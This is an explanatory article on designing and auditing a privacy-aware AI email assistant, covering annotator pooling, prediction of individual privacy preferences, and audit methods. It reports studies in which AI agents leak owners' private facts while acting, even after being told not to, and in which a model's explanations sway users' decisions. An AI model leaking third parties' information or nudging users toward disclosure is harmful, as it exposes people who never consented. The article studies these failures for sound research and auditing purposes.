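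Finally, the researchers checked the language models that marked the test responses. They labelled 30 of the test pairs themselves and used those labels as the reference. The annotators' majority view matched the reference labels with a kappa of 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. On average, language models scored 0.45 and 0.29 without seeing any annotations, and 0.54 and 0.37 when they could read the annotations for the other response in the pair.

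This is reasonable evidence that the annotations help, although 30 pairs is a small sample. But if most annotators thought mentioning the mother's job loss was acceptable and the researchers thought it was a leak, the calculation would count the annotators as wrong. Careful labelling by experts can correct mistakes caused by inattention, but it can't show whether the experts or the annotators are right about what a mother would mind.

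### What a value-sensitive process would add

Tamber and colleagues chose annotators for their reliability. Participants needed a university degree, fluent English and a strong record of approved work on Prolific. They lived in more than 20 countries, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't represent the world's users. A value-sensitive process would also choose annotators by their role. For each message to the manager, it would collect judgements from people who might send it, receive it or have their news shared in it.

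Recruiting a different group for every scenario would be expensive, but the team could randomly assign roles to annotators, as the plaza study did. One annotator would read the eyesight email as the administrator, another as the assistant principal and a third as the boy's mother. Three annotations from each role for all 1,350 pairs would total 12,150, about three and a half times as many as Tamber and colleagues collected. The team could save money by first collecting all three roles' views on a few hundred pairs to find out where the roles disagree.

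Imagining a role has limits, as the men in the plaza study showed. For the most serious subjects, the team should recruit people with direct experience of them, such as parents who have lost a job or adults whose relatives have Huntington's disease, and keep their judgements separate from the general pool. If 10 such people are pooled with 590 others, and all 10 reject a draft that everyone else prefers, the score gap is still ln 59, or about 4.08, in the draft's favour.

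Tamber and colleagues' method already comes close to treating annotators' reasons as a value-sensitive team would want. The judge reads each annotator's explanation alongside the labels, but the trained reward model loses this information. Keeping the reasons with the labels would let the team revisit a decision. For example, if most annotators objected to a disclosure because an insurer might see it, a new law against using such information might change their answer.

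The people described had less say. The researchers did ask annotators what would feel invasive or risky "for the subject", which is more than many developers ask, but the annotators were answering for someone invented by a language model. The researchers had good reason not to use real emails, since doing so would itself have violated privacy. They could still have asked people in similar positions to write some of the scenarios or to review the definitions of a leak and an omission. Other recent work has a narrower aim. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026), for instance, describes a method for training agents to reveal less about their users, an aim that, as worded, covers the user's chemotherapy but not the sister's divorce.

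Better recruitment wouldn't remove the need to combine the answers. The team could train one reward model for each role and reject any draft that scores too low on the model for the people described, but it would have to choose the cut-off. Tamber and colleagues accept that combining preferences into a single reward can "smooth over real and legitimate disagreement". People in the same role disagree too. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that acceptable disclosure can vary between users even in the same context, which is a reason to try predicting individual preferences as well. One father with Huntington's disease may want his children's managers to know why they need time off, while another would be horrified, and with a pooled reward model both families would get the same message.

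## Predicting one person's privacy preferences

The assistant could treat the two families differently if it learned each user's preferences instead of an average of everyone's. Each user would get drafts as open or guarded as they prefer, and the team wouldn't have to decide who was right. People with unusual views, which have little effect on a pooled reward model, would benefit most.

The cookie project found that people who face constant requests stop reading them, so an assistant can't rely on asking before every disclosure to learn what a user wants. It has to predict most answers from something the user has already supplied, such as a general statement or a record of earlier decisions. This works only if a person's choices are consistent enough to predict the next from earlier ones.

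### Nine versions of the same secret

*CIDER* tests this for personal messages. It uses 60 scenarios in which someone shares information in a way that breaks a privacy norm, taken from PrivacyLens, the test set that also supplied PrivAct's lists. A language model wrote nine versions of each message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who has survived violence by her partner. The vaguest version mentions only an unnamed friend with a healthier routine. The fullest names Emily and includes her morning jogs at the park, a support meeting and her first therapy session.

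The researchers recruited 169 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each one a single role for the whole study, giving 63 senders, 42 subjects and 64 recipients. About half learned that the sender was using an AI assistant. Each participant judged eight to ten scenarios, marking every version as comfortable or not, which produced 14,850 judgements. The table shows the percentage of people who accepted each version.

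| | Not identifiable | Partly identifiable | Fully identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.8 | 56.9 | 36.7 |
| Moderately detailed | 67.6 | 51.0 | 33.3 |
| Very detailed | 55.9 | 44.4 | 29.2 |

Identity mattered more than detail. People accepted a very detailed message about someone unidentifiable more often than a vague message that identified the person. Acceptance was likely to fall somewhat as messages became more detailed or identifying, because the instructions told participants to judge them on these two features and the survey highlighted both. The email assistant also can't do much to hide identity, since "my father" identifies him to anyone who knows the user.

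One person's answers in two scenarios differed on about 36% of versions on average, and two people's answers in the same scenario and role differed on about 41%. If everyone had answered at random at the rates in the table, two sets of answers would have differed on about 46%. A person's answers in another scenario predict their answers slightly better than a stranger's answers in the same scenario and role do, but neither predicts them well.

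### What changes with the role

*Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* compares roles in the same survey and finds no significant difference in overall acceptance, but people in different roles minded different things. When a message concerned a third person, recipients were less bothered by identifying details than senders and subjects were. When senders shared their own information, recipients were less bothered by the amount of detail. Only 42 people played the subject, so the lack of an overall difference is weak evidence that the father and the user would want the same thing.

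When an AI assistant was sending the message, participants objected more to identifying details and agreed less with one another. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.51 to 0.35 among recipients and from 0.43 to 0.31 among senders. A team that learned a user's preferences from emails the user wrote themselves might therefore overestimate what the user would let an AI assistant write.

The survey also included a questionnaire about each person's general need for privacy. People with a greater need were more sensitive to identifying details, but they didn't accept significantly fewer messages overall. An assistant would therefore probably learn little about new users' preferences by asking them how private they are.

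### Predicting the next answer

The *CIDER* researchers then asked 12 language models to predict a participant's nine answers in a new scenario. The models saw either no history or the participant's answers from up to six earlier scenarios. In some tests the researchers removed the text of those scenarios and messages, leaving only the answers, or the answers with labels for detail and identifiability. These are the percentages of correct predictions for four of the models:

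| Information about the participant | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 56.6 | 54.3 |
| Six sets of answers, no text | 65.9 | 66.6 | 56.6 | 51.9 |
| Six sets of answers with labels | 68.7 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 58.5 |
| Six sets of answers with full text | 72.5 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 57.8 |

Six scenarios contain 54 answers, so the best models gained about 11 percentage points from a fair amount of information. The starting point was also low. Without any history, GPT-5.4 did no better than giving the majority's answer for each of the nine versions, whatever the scenario, which would be right about 62% of the time.

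For most models, adding examples of a participant's decisions reduced one kind of error but increased the other. For very detailed, partly identifiable messages, GPT-5.4 without examples predicted "no" almost every time. It wrongly approved only 3% of the messages that participants had rejected, but wrongly rejected 93% of those they had accepted. With six examples, it wrongly approved 22% and wrongly rejected 48%. The model was more accurate overall, but an assistant that relied on it would leak more information. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer errors of both kinds on all nine versions when given examples.

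Accuracy of about 72% is weak support for letting an assistant send messages without asking. At the survey's average rates, people would accept 44 of 100 very detailed, partly identifiable messages and reject 56. GPT-5.4 with six examples would approve about 23 of the accepted messages and 12 of the rejected ones. If the assistant sent everything the model approved, about a third of the messages it sent would be ones people had rejected. For the vaguest versions, the share would still be about a fifth.

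Preferences about everyday messages may be easier to predict, since the researchers chose scenarios that break norms. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. But nobody knows how much predictions could improve, because the researchers never asked anyone the same question twice. In about a fifth of the sets, people accepted a more detailed message after rejecting a less detailed one that was just as identifiable. Some may have had a reason, and others may have clicked carelessly.

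*CIDER* compared GPT-5.4's predictions of a participant's answers with the average of other people's answers. The model's predictions were closer in 68% of cases and further away in 28%. This comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because the average came from about four people and, being a fraction, was usually partly wrong about any yes-or-no answer. Predictions this good could still help the assistant choose which draft to show first, since the user could correct a mistake before anyone else saw it.

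### Statements, precedents and changes inside the model

A written statement is easier to collect than a history. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people to describe how they felt about sharing personal information, which typically took about eight minutes. The participants then decided whether 14 phone apps should have access to data such as their location, contacts and photos. The researchers compared 14,682 of these decisions with those language models made with and without the statements.

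The statements raised GPT-4o's agreement with individual users from 66.5% to 70.4%, and a Mistral model's from 67.4% to 69.9%. The change for individual users ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33. Agreement tended to rise for people with strong, consistent views. Some of the users whose agreement fell most had written permissive statements and then refused most requests, or the reverse.

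Matching the user's first decision may be the wrong goal. When GPT-4o disagreed with a participant and explained why, the participant sided with the model 49% of the time. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was right or merely persuasive. An assistant could persuade someone to disclose more in the same way, although participants were much more willing to accept a stricter decision than a looser one.

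They also tested letting the model decide only when it was confident. With a very high confidence threshold for granting access and a low one for refusing it, GPT-4o would have handled 64% of requests without asking and never granted access that a user had refused. But 30% of those automatic decisions would have refused access the user wanted to give. For the email assistant, this would mean few leaks and many vague messages. The approach also depends on the model, since GPT-4o's confidence was higher when more people agreed with its decision, but GPT-4.1's was not.

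Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, treat earlier decisions as precedents. Their method has these steps:

1. A language model studies a user's past decisions and builds scales for that user, for example from the least to the most sensitive information and from the most to the least trusted recipient.
2. When a new request arrives, the system finds past requests that differ from it in at most one respect.
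3. If the user approved a past request that was at least as risky on the relevant scale, this counts as a vote for approval. If the user refused one that was no riskier, it counts as a vote for refusal.
4. The majority decides. If there are no votes, or the votes are tied, the system asks the user.

Suppose a user once let the assistant tell their manager the name of an illness. The assistant can then infer that it may, on the same terms, tell the manager about "a medical appointment", which reveals less. The user can look up the earlier decision to see the reason for this inference, which is easier to check than a language model's account of its own reasoning.

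Flemings and colleagues tested the method on existing surveys about smart speakers and student records, using 60 past decisions and 10 new requests for each of 802 people. They measured approvals with the F1 score, which is high only if most of the system's approvals are correct and it approves most of the requests that the user would approve. The method reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by up to 40.6% compared with a language model that read the same history. If the language model scored 0.80, for example, a 40.6% reduction would raise the score to about 0.88. The scores exclude requests that the system passed to the user instead of deciding itself.

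The logic also assumes that people's objections follow a scale. A scale on which risk rises with audience size would be wrong about the people in the plaza study who minded one nearby viewer more than thousands of viewers. The system builds separate scales for each user, so it might learn this exception, but only from someone who had already faced both choices.

*Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* addresses a later step, getting a model to follow preferences it has been given. The researchers wrote four policies for invented users, such as one that lets an assistant share health information but not contact details. They put each policy in the model's instructions, then asked the model for one personal fact at a time. When the policy should have turned an answer into a refusal, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 51% of the time and Gemma-3-4B 74% of the time.

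The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, small components that control which parts of the text a model uses. They identified the heads whose activity best distinguished facts the model should share from facts it should withhold, and adjusted those heads towards sharing or refusing while the model was answering. They combined the rates of wrongful refusal and wrongful sharing into one error score, the square root of the sum of their squares. This score fell from 71.1 to 6.8 in the best case and from 42.1 to 27.7 in the least successful one.

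They tested only small models, and a company that rents a model through the internet usually can't adjust the model's internals. The method also doesn't identify the user's preference, so the team would need to combine it with a statement or a history. But the failures of the written policies are a warning that an assistant can be given a user's preference and still not follow it.

### When the information is about someone else

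Predicting a user's preferences more accurately wouldn't necessarily protect the people they talk about, as an error reported in *CIDER* illustrates. A participant playing an athletics coach was comfortable with all nine versions of a scenario in which the coach tells a close friend about an athlete's recurring knee injury. GPT-5.4 predicted nine refusals on the grounds that the coach had a professional duty of confidentiality. *CIDER* correctly counts all nine predictions as wrong, but an assistant that acted on them would have protected the athlete.

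Forty of the 60 scenarios concern someone other than the sender. In those, a perfect model of the sender would reproduce whatever the sender is willing to say about other people. The phone study has a similar gap, because someone who lets an app read their contacts gives away other people's phone numbers, and those people had no say in the decisions the models tried to match. Flemings and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the information is always about the user.

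A user's preference therefore can't settle what the assistant may say about the father's diagnosis or the sister's divorce. The team could let a user's preference make drafts stricter than the general rule about relatives' health, but not looser. The team would still have to set that rule from the judgements of people in the father's and sister's positions, so all the difficulties of pooling judgements would return for these messages.

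If the father also used the assistant, it could apply his preferences to messages about him. But most people who appear in a user's mail won't have a profile. A refusal could also reveal something, since a son who learned that his father had blocked all mention of hospitals might guess why.

A user's choices about their own information may not reflect their preferences. A symposium report on privaci.info lists several things that limit people's control over their information, including workplace pressure, health needs and economic necessity. It describes privacy as a matter of social norms and governance as well as individual preference. Suppose an employee discloses an illness because the company won't otherwise grant leave. An assistant that learned from this message might conclude that the employee is comfortable sharing health information, and mention the illness to the next manager who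 asks about an absence.

### The privacy cost of learning preferences

To learn what a user wants to hide, the assistant has to know about it. "Never mention the clinic to my manager" is a useful instruction, but anyone who reads it learns that there is a clinic and that the user is worried about the manager finding out. A list of the user's past privacy decisions could reveal more than the user's mailbox, because it picks out the sensitive parts.

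*CIDER* describes a conflict between predicting accurately and protecting the user's history. The models that predict best usually run on a company's servers, so the history has to go there. A small model could keep it on the user's own device, but Qwen3.5-9B reached only 63.4% with six examples, hardly better than giving the majority's answer for each version. Precedents may be more promising for small models. Flemings and colleagues report larger gains with Gemma 3 4B, a small model, than with the leading models, and that their method still worked with as few as 20 past decisions.

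The team could also ask users to judge invented messages, as *CIDER* did, instead of collecting real ones. Ten scenarios took about 12 minutes in that study. The answers would still reveal something about the user, but they wouldn't contain the user's actual secrets. The assistant would need to repeat the exercise occasionally, because preferences can change after, say, a diagnosis or a new job.

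### Defaults and the menu of options

Designers still influence a personalised assistant's decisions, because every user starts from a default that can persist after the assistant has learned something about the user. Groschupp and colleagues looked at 31 permission requests that more than two-thirds of participants had refused. Without any personal information, GPT-4o granted three of them. After reading each user's statement, it still refused those three only 35% of the time on average, compared with 91% for the other 28.

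A designer who finds vague messages irritating could therefore choose an open default and expect many users to keep it, especially those who rarely correct a draft. The designer also decides how confident the assistant must be before it acts without asking. People's choices vary between areas of life, as they did in Wu and colleagues' permission study, so the designer would also have to decide how finely to divide the settings.

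Users can choose only from the options they see. *CIDER*'s participants could reject all nine versions, and did in about 13% of cases, but they couldn't suggest another. Someone who wanted the sender to ask Emily first couldn't say so in the ratings, and a model trained on those ratings wouldn't learn to suggest asking her.

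## Checking whose values the finished system follows

A hospital thinking of buying the assistant can't judge it by the team's statement of values, because a labelling guide, a weight or a default setting may work against people the team promises to protect, like the father. An auditor has to find out who made those choices, then test what the assistant does.

### A record of who decided what

The auditor can start by asking for a list of every choice that could change which messages the assistant sends. Part of the list might look like this:

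| Choice | Who made it, and when | Basis | Who had no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition: a leak is a disclosure the recipient doesn't need | Privacy lead, before the interviews | Contextual integrity | People described |
| Label: "family medical appointment" is acceptable | Three paid annotators, using the engineers' guide | Two votes to one | Families with an inherited disease |
| Weight: one leak is as bad as five omissions | Two engineers, before training | A guess | Users, recipients and people described |
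| Threshold: drop a type of disclosure if over 10% strongly object | Product manager, after seeing the scores | Earlier projects used similar figures | People described |

The dates matter because a manager who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can pick the winning draft.

The auditor can also check how much each choice matters. If the team kept the leak and omission scores of the drafts it rejected, the auditor can recalculate the totals with one leak counted as two omissions, or as ten, and see how often a different draft would be chosen. The ratio hardly matters if this changes three messages in 1,000, but if it changes 300, the results depend heavily on the engineers' guess. This is only an approximation, because an assistant trained with another ratio would also write different drafts.

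### Separate results for each role

A single leak rate can hide who bears the leaks. *CIDER*'s participants minded different things depending on their role, so the auditor should have users, recipients and people described judge the same drafts, and report each group's answers separately. The judges also need to see what the assistant had found in the mailbox, or they will miss omissions. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

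| Who judged the drafts | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 3% | 12% |
| Recipients | 2% | 20% |
| People described | 15% | 4% |

The average leak rate across the three groups is under 7%, which largely hides the problem for the people described. The high omission rate among recipients may involve the same messages, since a manager can want to know the very fact that the father wants withheld.

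The auditor should calculate each group's leak rate only from drafts that could have harmed that group, because including other drafts lowers the rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test drafts mention someone other than the user, and the people described object to 30 of them. The leak rate for those people is 15%, but counting all 1,000 drafts would lower it to 3%.

### A panel the designers did not recruit

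People the designers recruit may resemble them or already like the product, so the auditor should recruit a separate panel, for example through patients' organisations and a survey firm. The panel should include people in the father's and sister's positions. It also gives the auditor a reference that the builders didn't write, unlike the labels Tamber and colleagues used to check their AI judges.

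The panel should supply some of the test cases as well as the answers, because the designers can't write scenarios about problems they haven't thought of. Panel members who use the assistant could keep a two-week diary like the one Arzberger and colleagues used, recording what they asked for, how the response failed to fit and what they did about it. Cases from people who never see the assistant's messages would have to come from interviews.

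### A test of disagreements

The auditor can test whether the assistant's decisions match its designers' judgments or the panel's. In a hypothetical example, both groups mark the same drafts "send" or "withhold" without seeing what the assistant would do. The auditor keeps 100 drafts on which most of the designers give one answer and most of the panel give the other. If the groups disagree about one draft in five, they will have to judge about 500 drafts to produce these 100. The assistant's answer matches the designers' in 70 cases and the panel's in the other 30.

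An assistant that favoured neither group would side with the designers in about 50 of the 100 cases. The standard error, which measures how much that number typically varies by chance, is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The result of 70 is four standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high only about four times in 100,000, so the assistant tends to side with the designers on these cases.

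If the designers wanted to withhold the draft in 70 of the 100 cases, an assistant that withheld everything would score 70 without having learned anything about the designers' views. To prevent this, the auditor can use 50 cases in which only the designers would withhold the draft and 50 in which only the panel would, so that an assistant that always withholds scores 50.

The cases also need to differ from one another. If the auditor uses ten wordings of each of ten situations, and the assistant treats all ten wordings of a situation alike, the auditor effectively has ten cases. The standard error is then about 16 percentage points, so a result of 70% could easily be due to chance.

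The test can't show which group is right. The panel may not know that the assistant keeps a log, while the designers may never have had to hide an illness from an employer. The recorded reasons can help, since an objection based on a mistake about the software deserves less weight than one based on experience.

The test also can't show why the assistant's answers match its designers' views. The language model they started from may already have given similar answers. The auditor can check by running the same cases on the original model. If its answers matched the designers' views in 68 cases, the team's training data probably had little to do with the result.

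A score of 50 isn't necessarily good either, because the assistant would still be overruling the panel in half of its disagreements with the designers. The test also leaves out drafts on which the designers and panel agree, so it could miss an assistant that leaks information both groups want withheld. The auditor should report those cases separately. The auditor should also repeat the test for each role, because an assistant might side with the designers in 50 of their 100 disagreements with users but in 90 of their 100 disagreements with the people described.

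### People with uncommon opinions

Personalisation should help people whose views differ from the average, but these people may also be the hardest to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict how a particular person will rate a text, using 46 English datasets on topics such as hate speech, politeness and emotion. For each person, they compared the algorithms' errors with how often other people had rated the same texts differently from that person.

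The algorithms predicted ratings less accurately for people who disagreed more with others. Error was the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range. It rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 100, for example, a typical error of 20 points would rise to about 25 with one more standard deviation of disagreement.

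People who had supplied fewer ratings did not get significantly worse predictions. This suggests that asking people with unusual views for more answers might not help them much. However, Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people and didn't test whether predictions improve when the same person supplies more ratings.

The result may partly reflect noise. Some of the people who disagreed most may have answered carelessly, and random answers both differ from other people's and are hard to predict. None of the datasets concerned privacy, where people may be more or less consistent than they are about politeness. Still, the pattern held when the researchers left out any one of the six families of algorithms.

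The auditor could sort panel members by how often they disagree with the rest and report the assistant's prediction errors for each group. Asking everyone a few questions twice would help separate careless people from those with steady but uncommon views. If a father gives the same unusual answer both times and the assistant still predicts his answer wrongly, he has a fair complaint.

### Stated norms and conduct

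Asking an assistant about privacy norms isn't enough to check whether it follows them. PrivacyLens, the 2024 test set that supplied *CIDER*'s scenarios, compared models' answers to questions about privacy norms with what the models did when they carried out a user's instructions. Models that recognised a norm when asked about it still broke it when they acted. An assistant would probably give an auditor a sensible answer about whether to tell a manager about a relative's diagnosis, but it could still reveal the diagnosis while carrying out a task.

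Those models are now old, but newer ones can also fail to follow a norm they have been given. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) gave AI agents private facts about an invented owner and let them post on a simulated discussion site. They ran each model with and without an instruction not to disclose private information. With the instruction, the number of GPT-5's posts and replies that leaked private information fell from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-5-mini's fell only from 2,889 to 2,194.

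The auditor should therefore give the assistant a realistic mailbox and a task, then read everything it writes, including calendar entries and saved memories. Also asking the assistant which disclosures are appropriate would help identify the cause of a leak. An assistant that tells a manager about someone's diagnosis needs different training if it says such disclosures are appropriate than if it says they aren't.

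### What happens when other agents disclose

The manager may have an assistant too, and the two assistants may exchange messages before either person reads them. A test with one assistant and one request would miss any effect the assistants have on each other.

Priyanshu and colleagues looked for such an effect among 2,533 agents that used the simulated site for 25 simulated days. Each agent had about 97 private facts about its owner, and together they wrote about 111,000 posts and replies. A reply leaked private information 12.8% of the time when it came after a reply that had leaked some, compared with 1.6% when it came after one that hadn't. The rate for all replies was 1.8%.

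Agents were eight times as likely to leak information after another agent had. But the researchers didn't randomly assign agents to see a leak, and the topic of conversation could explain much of the difference. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in forums about agents' memory and tools to over 16% in the forum for introductions. In a thread where everyone introduces themselves, one leak will often follow another even if the agents don't influence each other.

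The researchers also used an AI model, GPT-5-nano, to count the leaks. They gave it each post and its author's profile but not the surrounding conversation, so it couldn't assess whether a disclosure suited the thread. They treat their counts as an upper bound.

Even if imitation caused the whole difference, it would account for only a small share of the leaks. The three percentages imply that only about 2% of replies followed a leak. More than four in five leaking replies therefore followed a reply that did not leak, so an assistant that ignored other agents entirely would still produce most of these leaks.

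An auditor could test for imitation directly. A colleague's assistant would write to ask for a new meeting time, saying "Dana has a scan on Thursday" in a random half of its messages and "Dana is away on Thursday" in the rest. The auditor would then count how often the user's assistant mentions the chemotherapy in its reply. About 80 trials of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one on the simulated site. If mentioning Dana's scan only doubled the leak rate from 1.6%, the auditor would need about 1,400 trials of each.

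### How often value-sensitive projects check their results

Value-sensitive design calls for moving back and forth between its three kinds of investigation, but published projects seldom report doing so. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, examined 219 papers from 1996 to 2016. Of these, 106 applied none of the three investigations, and another 63 dealt only with defining values. Seventeen developed a technology using all three, and four of those reported returning to an earlier investigation.

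Those four include the browser-cookie project and CodeCOOP, the knowledge-sharing tool. Two of the method's best-known successes are therefore unusual examples of it.

The documentation was also patchy. Only three of the 17 projects described a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders. Seven acknowledged that values might conflict, but the only structured and reproducible method any of them offered for handling conflicts was value dams and flows. An auditor using these papers to fill in a table of who decided what would have to leave many cells empty.

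The record for AI is no better on this point. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies that applied the method to AI. Twenty-one carried out all three investigations, a much larger share than in the earlier review, but only one of the 37 reported repeating any phase of the design. Some researchers collected users' feedback on a system or prototype but left the redesign for later. The studies took values from published work or the researchers' own outlook more often than from stakeholders.

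These counts may understate what design teams do. Teams sometimes revise a design without writing about it. Cociancig and Heuer also excluded studies that altered the method, which could rule out projects like the Wikipedia one, where volunteers gave feedback on prototypes. Only one of the 37 studies mentioned generative AI, so the review contains hardly any evidence about assistants that write messages.

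A finished design that reflects stakeholders' stated values isn't evidence that those people are better off. Winkler and Spiekermann don't count how often researchers measured a system's effects on people, but they ask experienced researchers to publish more practices that they have evaluated for long-term effects. Some researchers do study effects. CodeCOOP's team evaluated the tool after its release, and *Evaluating value mediation in patients with chronic low-back pain using virtual reality* is about how a technology affects what its users value.

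To collect some of that evidence, the assistant's team could randomly give half of the offices that buy the assistant a version trained on ordinary pooled labels, and the other half a version trained on separate judgements from users, recipients and the people described. After six months, the team could ask people in both groups of offices what they had learned about colleagues' families that they would rather not have known. The team would also need to contact some of those relatives, without telling them anything the assistant had withheld.
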